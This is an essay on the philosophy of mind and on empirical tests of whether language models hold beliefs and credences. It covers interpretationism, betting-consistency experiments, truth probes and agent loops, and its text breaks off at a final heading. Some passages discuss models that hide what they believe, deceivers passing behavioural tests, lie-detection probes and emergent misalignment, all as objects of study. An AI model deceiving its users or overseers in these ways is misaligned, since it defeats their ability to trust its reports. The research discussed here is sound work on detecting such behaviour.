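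Since Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other, the same behaviour can fit more than one combination of the two. A dog that believed the food was in the right box and wanted to avoid food would also walk to the left. We dismiss this possibility because we have seen the dog eat. The action criterion therefore works well only when we have some independent idea of what the creature wants.

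### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett approached belief through prediction, and *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) explains his view by distinguishing three ways to predict what a system will do. When we take the physical stance, we work out the system's future from its present state and the laws of physics. When we take the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was built or evolved to do, as we do with an alarm clock. When we take the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We attribute to it the beliefs it ought to have, given what it can perceive and what has happened to it, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs. Then we predict that it will act rationally on them. If an animal is dehydrated and can see a pool, we predict that it will go to the pool, unless it also believes that a predator is waiting there.

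Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He thought the pattern that the predictor picks out is objectively there in the behaviour, even if nothing inside the system explicitly represents the belief.

We should take the intentional stance only when it gives us predictions we couldn't feasibly get otherwise, and we should attribute beliefs and desires in no more detail than those predictions need. Dennett allowed that it can be useful to treat a thermostat as wanting to keep something steady. But a thermostat can't tell a room from a fish tank, so it doesn't believe that the room is too hot. At most it believes that some unspecified thing has too much of some unspecified property.

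In "What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide" (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman turn this approach into a formula. A system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote this formula in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* as a leading statement of interpretationism. The phrase "well enough" allows for mistakes and lapses, which people also make, but the formula doesn't specify how many a believer may make.

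### How the two accounts differ

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out how similar the two accounts are. Neither requires any particular internal structure, and both count speech as behaviour. However, someone who follows Ramsey looks at what a state does for the creature that has it, whereas an interpretationist looks at how much attributing the state improves our predictions of the creature's behaviour.

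In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as it cools and switches on the heating. If we count the set temperature as a goal, the bent strip causes what would serve that goal if the room were cold, so it functions as a belief that the room is cold. But anyone who knows how thermostats are built can predict this without mentioning beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that interpretationists can exclude such devices by requiring that attributing beliefs to them explain more than their design does. On Stalnaker's definition, they think, even a simple program that learns by trial and error could have beliefs.

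Ned Block's lookup-table machine separates the accounts in the other direction. We could predict its conversation very well by attributing sensible beliefs to it, but it has no state about the food that guides its replies. An interpretationist who thinks prediction is enough has to accept the machine as a believer. Someone who requires a guiding state can refuse. (Stalnaker's definition mentions only dispositions, so he might have to side with the interpretationist here.)

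### Predicting answers about Balzac

Frankish applied the intentional stance to ChatGPT 3.5 by asking it about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. It answered that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. It then answered that he was not in Rome on his wedding day and that his bride was in Berdychiv too. Frankish also asked where Sally should go if Balzac was her favourite author and she wanted to see the town where her favourite author married. ChatGPT answered Berdychiv.

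Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. Predicting them from the physical stance is hopeless because the model has billions of weights. From the design stance, we can predict that the model will give a suitable reply, but not which one. He compares this with talking to a model trained on a language you don't know. You could be confident that its replies would be appropriate without knowing what they would be.

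The test is informal, and in another trial ChatGPT put the wedding in Paris. Frankish doesn't think such lapses destroy the pattern. He concludes that, by the interpretationist standard, language models have a great many beliefs. The left-box case gives the same result. Someone who supposes that the model believes the food is in the left box can predict that it will call the right box empty and send a hungry visitor to the left one.

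### Shanahan on what a believer must be able to do

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, thinks that this use of "believes" is a convenient shorthand. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022; journal version 2024), he imagines Alice asking Bob which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it's Burundi, and Alice gets the same answer from BOT, an imaginary question-answering system built on a language model. Alice might say that both of them knew. Shanahan doesn't object to her saying so, but he denies that BOT knows or believes anything in the sense that Bob does.

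Bob could find out whether he is right by looking at a map, going there, asking someone who knows the region, or arguing the matter out with Alice. According to Shanahan, a person or system can have any beliefs about the world we share only if it can update them appropriately in light of evidence from that world. This is a general ability, so Bob can meet the requirement without checking this particular answer.

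Shanahan applies this separately to the bare model (the network with its trained weights) and to the larger system that runs the conversation. He argues that the bare model only generates likely continuations of text. It generates "Burundi" after one sequence just as it generates "little star" after "Twinkle, twinkle", and nobody would say the second shows that it knows that twinkle twinkle little star. He says the bare model is therefore not the kind of thing that can have beliefs, so crediting it with them is a category mistake. It makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but a simple system like BOT has no more means of checking its claims than the bare model inside it.

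He allows that some systems containing a language model might have beliefs. He would find the intentional stance more compelling if a system regularly consulted reliable sources and corrected itself. He also says that talk of belief would be less problematic for a model that formed hypotheses about images, tested them and learned from the results. A robot would resemble us more in an important respect if it shared our surroundings. He qualifies each of these cases. For robots, he notes that those of 2022 used language for a handful of tasks and had not learned it by living among people who speak.

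The argument about likely continuations is the weaker part of his case. The nursery rhyme shows that a model can predict a word without believing anything, but it doesn't follow that the model never relies on a belief to predict one. Millière and Buckner call that kind of inference the redescription fallacy.

The requirement about evidence doesn't depend on that step. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein respond to a similar argument, drawn from the philosopher Grace Helton. According to this argument, you believe something only if you can change your mind when you meet strong evidence against it, and a model's weights stay fixed after training. They reply that a model still learns within a conversation. When the user reveals that the food was in one hand all along, the model gives up its earlier answer.

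Shanahan could answer that the model has only received another sentence. Most people's beliefs about Burundi also come from sentences, but Bob can sometimes settle a question without relying on what someone else says, which a text-only model in a chat can never do. The model can notice that two of the user's statements are inconsistent, but it can't open the box to see which is right. Shanahan's requirement here combines action with grounding, since checking is an action that connects a believer's beliefs more closely to the world.

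### Whether a reply is an action

A text-only model can't open boxes, but it can produce replies, and a reply might be an action. Goldstein and Levinstein defend this by imagining a human whose whole life consists of typing. They see no reason why such a person couldn't have beliefs and desires. Many ordinary actions take place in text, such as accepting an offer by email.

Goldstein and Levinstein also cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. GPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share as responder if it had already played the proposer. The older ChatGPT model made higher offers as proposer after playing the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that the models can use game theory to deal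 with other players.

In such a game, typing "accept" ends the round and fixes the payments, so it is hard to deny that the model does something. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model has a plan, because the model's input includes the earlier turns, which could change its offers even if it pursues no aim across the rounds.

"The food is in the left box" is less clear than "accept", because someone who says it may be doing several things. Frankish uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's classification, in which a speaker says something, does something in saying it (such as informing or warning), and may do something further by saying it (such as convincing the hearer). The model at least produces the sentence, but to learn from this what it believes, we need to know what it is trying to do in producing it.

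Suppose that a language model wants to tell the user where the food is. Its reply would satisfy that desire if the food were in the left box, so on Stalnaker's definition the model believes that the food is there. Now suppose that the model only wants to write what fits the typed account. The reply satisfies this desire wherever the food is, as long as the account mentions the left box, so the model has a belief about the text but none about the food. The defence therefore has to establish what the model wants, as well as that its reply is an action.

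### What a model could want from a conversation

Frankish argues that a language model has no desire to inform anyone. Under Dennett's strategy, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People need food, safety and each other's help, and they talk partly to get these things. A language model doesn't keep itself alive or reproduce, and informing or warning us doesn't benefit it.

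This leaves a puzzle, because we predict the model well by treating it as saying things, and rational agents have reasons for what they say. Frankish solves it by comparing the model to a chess computer. To predict a chess computer, we have to suppose that it believes certain moves are good and that it wants to play chess, but not that it enjoys winning.

By analogy, Frankish proposes that language models want to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to produce text that would be cooperative by the standards of human conversation. Frankish takes these standards from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a contribution should be informative enough, truthful or well supported, relevant and clear. A user can change the rules for one session, for example by asking for fiction or verse. On this account, ChatGPT said that Balzac had married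 in Berdychiv because it wanted to play the game and believed that saying so was a good move. It believed this because it believed that Balzac had married there and that the fact was relevant.

If we considered only their words, people could also be playing the chat game. Frankish says we attribute more desires to people because their speech fits with much other behaviour that the chat game doesn't explain. He also considers whether the model's goal could instead be to predict the next word. To predict anything from that goal, we would have to attribute to the model detailed beliefs about which word follows which, and we would do no better than with the design stance. He concludes that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs and only one desire. Frankish reports that Dennett approved of this approach.

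One can doubt that a model without needs must also lack desires. Post-training favours replies that people find helpful, and it might give a model something that works like a desire to help, even though the model needs nothing. Frankish regards this training as practice at the chat game, and he can also treat refusing to answer as following another of the game's rules. But each added rule makes the single desire to play the game less simple, and its simplicity was the main reason for preferring it.

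Frankish himself raises the more serious objection that if the model is only playing with sentences, its beliefs may be only about sentences. It might believe that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good thing to write, without believing anything about Balzac. He suspects that we would predict the same replies whether we took its beliefs to be about Balzac or only about sentences, in which case an interpretationist should regard these descriptions as two ways of saying the same thing.

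The left-box example suggests that the two descriptions are not always equivalent. Grice's standard allows well-supported statements, and the typed account supports "The food is in the left box" even when the person has secretly kept the food. The belief that this is a good sentence to write would then be true, but the belief that the food is in the left box would be false. If the two descriptions predict the same replies but differ on whether the model has made a mistake, we can't choose between them from its replies alone.

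### Strong evidence for representations, weaker evidence for dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of belief into whether language models represent the world internally and whether they have stable dispositions to act on what they represent.

They go through five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation: internal states must carry information, be used, have a function acquired through selection, take part in recognisable reasoning, and mirror the structure of what they represent. They find good evidence that language models meet each condition, including the experiments on Othello-GPT, and conclude that the models have robust internal representations.

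They consider the evidence from action suggestive but inconclusive. Their main worry is that a small change in the wording of a prompt can produce a very different answer, which makes it hard to describe the system as pursuing a goal by various means. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, found an example in games where one player divides money with another. Most models preferred equal shares, but they shifted towards keeping more for themselves when the prompt hid the social setting. People's choices also depend on how the options are described, so a shift like this doesn't rule out desires, though it does make them harder to identify.

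Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies to the worry. One is to attribute beliefs and desires to an instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation, instead of to the model as a whole. An instance playing chess may try to win throughout its game, even if another instance cares only about a poem. Simon, a commenter on the blog pauldfr who defends this view with Harvey Lederman, thinks it is a mistake to look for a single set of beliefs for the whole model. The reply works only if each instance is fairly steady. It doesn't help when the answer changes from "left" to "right" within one conversation and nothing new has happened.

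Their other reply is that the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it. Its beliefs could then stay the same while its statements vary. This reply defends the claim that the model has beliefs by supposing that it sometimes says what it doesn't believe, so we need some way to tell when it is doing so.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the question of whether a model has beliefs is easier for philosophers who take beliefs to be internal representations, because researchers can examine every part of a network. But a representation that doesn't reliably guide what the model does would still not count as a belief. They add that researchers dispute whether models internally mark sentences as true or false.

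### Believing something and being disposed to say it

Suppose the user types that the food is in the left box, then confides that it is really in one hand. The user also tells the model to answer "in the left box" whenever anyone asks where the food is. The model is now disposed to give that answer. But if the user then asks it to write a private note to help a friend find the food, it writes that the food is in the hand.

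In this case, speech is enough to distinguish what the model believes from what it is disposed to say. An interpretationist can predict both the answer and the note by supposing that the model is following an instruction and believes the food is in the hand. An interpretationist who supposed that it believes the food is in the left box would predict the wrong note.

The separation becomes harder if the user tells the model to keep up the pretence in everything it writes, including its notes. A person would eventually get hungry and open the hand, but the model never gets hungry. We could still ask it to stop pretending, and what it would write then is part of its dispositions. But if a model would maintain the story whatever anyone typed, everything it could ever write would fit two explanations equally well. It might believe that the food is in the left box, or it might believe that the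 food is in the hand and have a fixed aim of hiding it. We rarely face this choice with dogs, but a language model's goals are much harder to know.

An interpretationist can reply that two attributions with the same predictions describe the same state of affairs, or can choose the simpler attribution, which leaves out the hidden aim. Someone who thinks beliefs are internal states will say that there is a fact about which attribution is correct, and that only examining the network could reveal it.

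Dennett's own distinction between beliefs and opinions suggests another way to describe the model. In Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, a character reads aloud from a newspaper that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. Dennett never forgot the sentence, and he said he might bet on its truth in a quiz show. He called this attitude an opinion. An opinion is directed at a sentence, shows mainly in what a person says, and requires little understanding. He contrasted opinions with the beliefs we get from perception, which we needn't put into words. (Frankish chose Balzac for his test because of this passage.)

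Frankish finds the beliefs of language models similar to opinions, but he notes that people also use their opinions to decide what to do. Someone who accepts that they should avoid monosodium glutamate, and that a brand of crackers contains it, will not buy the crackers. A text-only model can write that the crackers are best avoided, but it cannot itself buy or avoid them. The closest available test is to ask the model for decisions as well as statements, as Smolin and Wilder do, and to see whether one degree of belief predicts both.

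## Measuring whether a model's statements and decisions fit one belief

Beliefs come in degrees. Someone can be almost certain that the food is in the left box, or just think it more likely to be there than in the right one. Philosophers call this degree of confidence a credence. If a model has credences, they should show in both the probabilities it states and the decisions it makes, so researchers can check whether the two agree.

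Suppose a user types that they put the food in the right box about one time in four, and otherwise in the left. The model reports a 25% probability that the food is in the right box. The user then offers it a bet that wins r points if the food is in the right box and loses 1 point if it isn't. If the probability of winning is p, the average gain is

p × r − (1 − p) × 1

The bet's expected gain is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). At r = 2 the break-even probability is 1/3, and a model that believes the probability of 0.25 it reported should refuse, because it would lose 0.25 points on average (0.25 × 2 − 0.75). At r = 4 the break-even probability is 1/5, and the model should accept, because it would gain 0.25 points on average (0.25 × 4 − 0.75). A model that refused both bets might just be cautious about losing. But if it accepted the first and refused the second, it would be turning down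 better odds on the same event, and no degree of belief could explain that if it were trying to win points.

### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder built a test on this idea, with 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment, and the unknown is which of two groups gave the higher average answer.

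The model answers 16 questions about each case. Three ask how likely the unknown is: one asks for a number, one for an answer on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 ask for a decision. One is a direct question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 present four break-even points in three ways each. For the break-even point of 20%, the model might read that it wins 4 points or loses 1, that it should screen if the probability is at least 20%, or that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. Anyone who only wanted the best average result would answer all three the same way. The other bets win 2, 9 or 19 points, for break-even points of 33.3%, 10% and 5%.

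Smolin and Wilder then suppose that a single hidden number, z, lies behind all 16 answers about a case. It runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief. They link it to each decision by the formula

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

Here aⱼ = 1 means that the model takes the action described in question j, such as accepting the bet, and logit(p) is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The number z varies from case to case, while αⱼ and βⱼ depend only on the question. Together, αⱼ and βⱼ set the tipping point, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to act or not. The slope βⱼ is always positive, so a stronger belief makes the action more likely. A larger βⱼ makes the model's choices change more sharply around the tipping point.

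Suppose a model's tipping points are exactly where the arithmetic puts them, and z is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. The bet at r = 4 has its tipping point at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, so the formula gives odds of (4/3)^β that the model accepts it. With a slope of β = 10, the model accepts this bet about 95% of the time and the bet at r = 2 only about 2% of the time. With a slope of 1, it accepts the bet at r = 4 57% of the time and the bet at r = 2 40% of the time, so its belief has little effect on which bets it takes.

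For the stated probability, Smolin and Wilder assumed that the answers scatter around z. They estimated all these quantities from one set of cases and tested them on another. For each new case, they estimated z from only the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. These predictions would have failed if a model's decisions had little to do with the likelihoods it stated.

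### What a single number predicts

The main score for the predictions was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in their answers. The weaker of the nine models scored much lower, and their choices tended to rise with z, but only loosely.

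Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers, but this didn't improve the predictions. If the models had used one estimate for their statements and another for their decisions, a second number should have helped.

A harder test excluded from the fitting one of the three ways of presenting a decision, a whole domain, or both. Predictions for the most capable models remained highly accurate. For example, a formula fitted to kidney disease and social science experiments could predict decisions about werewolves. The weaker models' choices were much harder to predict without examples from the same setting.

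The weaker models' choices also depended on how the question framed the same decision. They often needed a higher degree of belief to act if the question called the action a bet. Smolin and Wilder compared three models' estimated tipping points with those in the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest, and the small Gemma 3 4B and the mid-sized Qwen3 32B were further off. Reluctance to bet might reflect a dislike of risk, which is common in people too, so it doesn't show that a model has no belief. A model that always waited until it thought an event was 40% likely before accepting odds of 4 to 1 would break the rule in the arithmetic above, but we could still infer from its choices how likely it thought the event was.

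For the best models, the laborious procedure was largely unnecessary. The answer to the one question that asked for a number achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other available answers combined. For weak models, a single stated probability was much less predictive.

A simple risk calculator might do just as well on the kidney questions by computing a probability from the patient's age and blood pressure and comparing it with a threshold we typed in. But we don't credit the calculator with beliefs, because we can predict it from its design alone, like the thermostat. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, agrees that predictability is not enough and, like Dennett, requires the predictions to come from treating the system as an at least somewhat rational agent. The language models fit this description better than the calculator because they form estimates from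 accusations in a game and descriptions of experiments as well as from medical data. This is the kind of evidence interpretationists look for. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

### Studies in which words and decisions came apart

Earlier work had found a much worse fit. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked the models how likely each event was. In a separate prompt, they gave the model an imaginary $100, showed it the market's probability, and told it to bet. A model that thinks an event is 60% likely should bet on "yes" if the market puts it at 45%. In every version of the test, each model bet on the side its own estimate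 favoured at most 79% of the time, and in many versions the GPT models bet against their own estimates more often than not.

The models could mostly handle such a bet, as six of the seven always chose the right side when the event was a fair coin toss. Being well calibrated didn't make them consistent either. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the things it calls 80% likely come true.) The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged only 0.17 across all the experiments.

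Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong, to see whether they would give up unsure answers more readily than confident ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is none, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a related failure. The models' stated confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right, but they kept answering when a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty and abstaining would have been better.

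Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) came to a milder conclusion in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked them to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then checked whether the decisions revealed anything that the stated probabilities had left out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in 40 of them. If those 40 turn out to have it more often than the other 60, the model must have used information about the patients that its "30%" didn't convey.

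Yamin and colleagues found such leftover information in all 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks, but the amounts were mostly small. Knowing a model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5 or 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. They also tested whether the models' choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did so in nine combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on children with fever.

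Yamin and colleagues assume almost nothing about what a model wants, which matters because the same behaviour can fit different combinations of belief and desire. They do assume that the value of a decision depends only on the decision and whether the patient is ill. Without this assumption, one could explain any pattern of diagnoses with an odd enough preference, such as a wish to diagnose heart disease in everyone over 60, and one could infer nothing about belief from the choices.

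These studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Those that Pal and colleagues tested are older than the strongest ones in the later work, and Smolin and Wilder also found incoherence in weak models. The studies also define success differently. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the best bet given the model's stated probability. Smolin and Wilder learned from other cases how each model turns belief into choice, then tested whether its choices were predictable. The imaginary model that waits for 40% before taking odds of 4 to 1 would do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

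The betting prompt also contained the market's probability, which the models hadn't seen when they gave their own. A sensible forecaster might move towards it. But a model that started at 60% and moved part of the way to a market probability of 45% would still find "yes" the better bet, so this can't explain a confident bet on "no". A model that fully adopted the market's figure would have no reason to prefer either side, and the prompt required it to bet anyway. Whatever the models were following was fairly stable, because the sides they chose under two different goals had a correlation of about 90%.

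Pal and colleagues suggest that the methods for eliciting confidence may miss the belief the model acts on, or that the model may have no fixed confidence at all. They suspect both are partly true. Smolin and Wilder's results make the second explanation less likely for the strongest recent models, at least in the three domains they studied.

### Doubts about measuring confidence

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) say it is plausible that models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They argue that even if models do have them, researchers may be measuring something else, and they raise problems for each of the three usual ways of measuring credences.

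The simplest way to measure a model's credence in a claim is to ask the model. But a model picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so it might answer "70%" once and "80%" the next time with nothing else changed. It has also learned from text how people express confidence, so it could produce a plausible figure that isn't based on any credence of its own.

A researcher can instead ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers. The trouble is that the count depends on a setting that the user chooses. The network gives each token k a raw score xₖ, and the last step turns the scores into probabilities:

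pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T)

Suppose that at a temperature of T = 1 a model answers "left" 75% of the time and "right" 25%, or odds of 3 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds rise to 9 to 1, and it answers "left" 90% of the time. At T = 2 they fall to about 1.7 to 1, or 63%. The model's weights are the same throughout, so these percentages can't all be its confidence. Keeling and Street see a case for treating the temperature used in training, usually 1, as the right one. They add that nobody has explained why a credence should show up in the spread of answers at any temperature.

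The third way is to use the probability that the model gives to a particular token, such as "True". This is the probability of a piece of text, so it can differ from the model's credence in a proposition. For example, if a model might begin its answer with "left", "the" or "it's", the probability of "left" is lower than its confidence that the food is on the left.

Smolin and Wilder's procedure avoids some of these problems. It doesn't treat any single answer as the belief, and random variation partly cancels out over 16 questions. Smolin and Wilder also ran every model at a temperature of 1. But combining answers doesn't remove an error that all the answers share. If training had taught a model to overstate its confidence and to decide accordingly, z would reflect the overstated confidence.

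Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute credences, or degrees of confidence, to models mean mental states that help cause what the models do. By contrast, an observer calculates the number z from a model's answers, and those answers alone can't settle whether any state in the network corresponds to it. Yamin and colleagues similarly concede that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass their tests.

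### Looking for the belief inside the network

The alternative is to look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false. In an early attempt, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on a model's activations as it processed statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", and the probes distinguished true statements from false ones quite well. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the same kind of probe on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, about the same as guessing. It stayed there even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences.

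So the probes had picked up something that correlates with truth in sentences without a "not". Many properties do, such as being easy to confirm online or being believed by most people in Western countries. A second method, by Collin Burns and colleagues, looked for a state that gives consistent answers to a statement and its negation, without using labels for which statements were true. It proved fragile too, because these other properties also meet that consistency requirement.

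After these failures, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four standards for calling an internal state belief-like:

- Accuracy: the state should mostly match the facts on questions to which the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and survive rewording. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true.
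- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and people.
- Use: the model should rely on the state when it works out what to write.

A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for researchers' convenience, since a model could track the truth in a piecemeal way that is hard to read. They also mention some evidence against uniformity from a study in which the direction that separated true from false in a model's activations was different for positive and negative statements about cities.

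The standard of use matters most for an action criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with a model asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Researchers would find the internal state that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" and shift it towards representing that claim as false. If the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that the state had been guiding its advice. But what a model writes generally depends on its aims too. An honest model and a deceptive one would write different things, even though both do better with true beliefs.

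Herrmann and Levinstein turned to internal states partly because they thought bets would not work on models. Paying people for accurate forecasts gives them a reason to report what they think, but a model can't receive the money and might not want it. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that behaviour is better evidence than Herrmann and Levinstein expected. Hypothetical bets can't give a model a reason to be honest, but strong models still answer them in a way that fits their other answers.

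Later probes handle negation much better. *Truth is Universal* reports a classifier that distinguishes simple true statements from false ones, including negated ones, with 94% accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95% accuracy. The second result is more interesting because a lie detector has to separate what a model writes from what its internal states indicate. If reliable, it could help detect deception in a model whose written output is consistently deceptive. However, high accuracy does not show whether the model uses the state that the probe has found.

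*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests coherence by putting an affirmed or denied premise before the statement. A similar test for the boxes would tell the model that someone has moved the food to the right box, or that nobody has, and then probe its state for "The food is in the left box." If the reading is the same in both cases, the probe has not found what the model takes to be true. The paper links this to what Chalmers calls propositional interpretability, the project of explaining a network through attitudes such as belief.

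The two approaches depend on each other. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that the search for internal attitudes depends on evidence from behaviour, and Smolin and Wilder likewise think researchers can use behavioural tests to specify what to look for inside a model. Researchers could, for instance, look for an internal state that carries z, alter it, and see whether the stated probability and all 13 decisions shift together. If they did, the evidence for belief would be much stronger than either method could provide alone.

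### Weights, instance or persona

Suppose one user tells a model that the food is in the left box, and another user tells it that the food is in the right box. The model answers "left" in the first conversation and "right" in the second. The trained weights are identical in both, so the belief that the food is on the left can't belong to the weights. The better candidate for the believer is the instance, the model as it runs in one conversation. But every instance will answer that Paris is in France, whatever is in its context, and it seems natural to attribute this belief to the weights. A third candidate is the persona, the character the model presents in conversation, such as its default assistant. Smolin and Wilder cite Chalmers's manuscript "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025) among the works that distinguish these candidates.

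They then measured how far instances of the same model agree. For each of 30 cases per domain, two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reasoned five separate times without having to settle on a number. They started five new runs from each piece of reasoning and asked for a probability in each run, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning were more alike than other answers about the same case. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically explained about half of the variation within a case.

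For each case, they also asked the models all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers generally predicted each other better when they followed the same piece of reasoning, but answers that followed different pieces usually still predicted each other to some extent. So the weights give all instances similar starting points, and each instance's reasoning then moves its estimate. This favours attributing some beliefs to the model and others to the instance. People's estimates also depend on which considerations happen to occur to them, so this variation is not evidence that the instances lack beliefs.

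Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which of the things associated with a language model, if any, is a mind. They find three answers strongest. The first is roughly the instance, which they call the virtual instance. They support this answer by arguing that attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes later ones, sustains connections over the conversation that resemble psychological ones. The other two answers are the persona within one instance and the persona the model has across its conversations.

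The case for personas comes from research into what produces them inside a network. One finding is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way also changes how it behaves in areas the training didn't cover. As Wilder describes it, the model seems to take on a character that would explain the trained behaviour. If a persona is a set of traits that change together like this, it could more plausibly have beliefs than a mere style of writing could. Beckmann and Butlin call the two persona views promising alternatives to the first view.

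The choice matters when a user asks a model to play someone who thinks the Earth is flat. The model might answer all 16 questions coherently in that role, stating a high probability and betting accordingly. Smolin and Wilder's method would then yield a high z for a flat Earth. On a persona view, the character could believe it while the default assistant doesn't. If the believer is the instance, we have to decide whether it believes this or is only pretending. Wilder asks whether a model is better seen as a platform that simulates several agents or as one agent that plays all the characters and has beliefs of its own. A probe could provide evidence, because a single agent should still represent the Earth as round while it plays the part. Smolin and Wilder varied the models' reasoning but not their characters, so their results don't decide between these views.

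### Decisions that consist of text

In each of Smolin and Wilder's 13 decisions, the model wrote some reasoning and then chose one of two options, such as "Accept the bet" or "Decline the bet". These choices were never carried out, so the model neither won nor lost points, no patient received a test, and no player left the game of Werewolf. Each decision was also a single choice about one yes-or-no question.

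Writing out the reasoning first may have helped the strong models be consistent. A model can write that it puts the probability at 25%, work out that the break-even point is 20%, and accept. Part of the gap between strong and weak models could therefore come from differences in arithmetic skill. But arithmetic alone wouldn't make a model's statements and decisions agree, because the model also has to reach similar estimates each time it is given the case in a new prompt.

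Someone who doubts that replies are actions can say that the experiment compared statements with other statements. On this view, it shows that strong models are consistent in what they write about a case, while weaker models often weren't, as many people expected. It doesn't show that a model would stick to its 25% if it had something to lose by accepting the bet.

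## Judging models that use tools or control robots

A model that bets imaginary points loses nothing by betting badly, but an agent's choices have consequences, because the software around the model (its harness) carries them out and shows the model what happened.

Suppose a user asks a software agent to email them a report, and says it is in a folder called "left", next to one called "right". The harness puts the request into the model's prompt. The model writes a command to list the contents of the "left" folder, the harness runs it, and the computer returns an empty list. The harness adds this result to the record of the task and calls the model again. The model then lists the "right" folder, finds the report and sends it.

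### What the loop adds

In each round of the loop, the agent observes something, records it, decides what to do, acts, and receives the result, which becomes its next observation. Van Duijn and colleagues also require an agent to use this feedback to adapt its behavior.

The loop gives a model several things that it lacks in a plain chat, including outputs that have direct consequences. A chat model's answer of "left" does nothing until a user acts on it, but if the agent looks in the wrong folder, the report stays unsent. What the agent finds can also correct it. The empty list reaches the model as text, just as the user's mistaken statement did, but it depends on what is in the folder and not on what anyone believes is there. This meets part of Shanahan's demand that a believer be able to check its claims against something other than people's word.

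The harness provides the agent's memory. The network keeps nothing from one call to the next, so it can take the empty folder into account only because the record shows that the folder was empty. An agent can also save notes in a file and read them in a later session. Finally, the agent pursues one goal over many steps, which makes the goal easier to identify. When one way of finding the report fails, the agent tries another, much as the dog goes round a chair.

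Even if the model only writes whatever best fits the record, it can keep doing so only by tracking where the report is, because the folders now determine part of the record. In the chat, by contrast, a model that tracked the typed account and ignored the food would have given the same answers.

The software agent has this advantage only for things its tools can reach. It can open folders but not the boxes on the kitchen floor, so if the user asks about food in the left box, the agent is in the same position as the chat model unless it can consult a camera feed. A software agent might therefore meet an action criterion for beliefs about files before it meets one for beliefs about food.

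### Beliefs stored as English sentences

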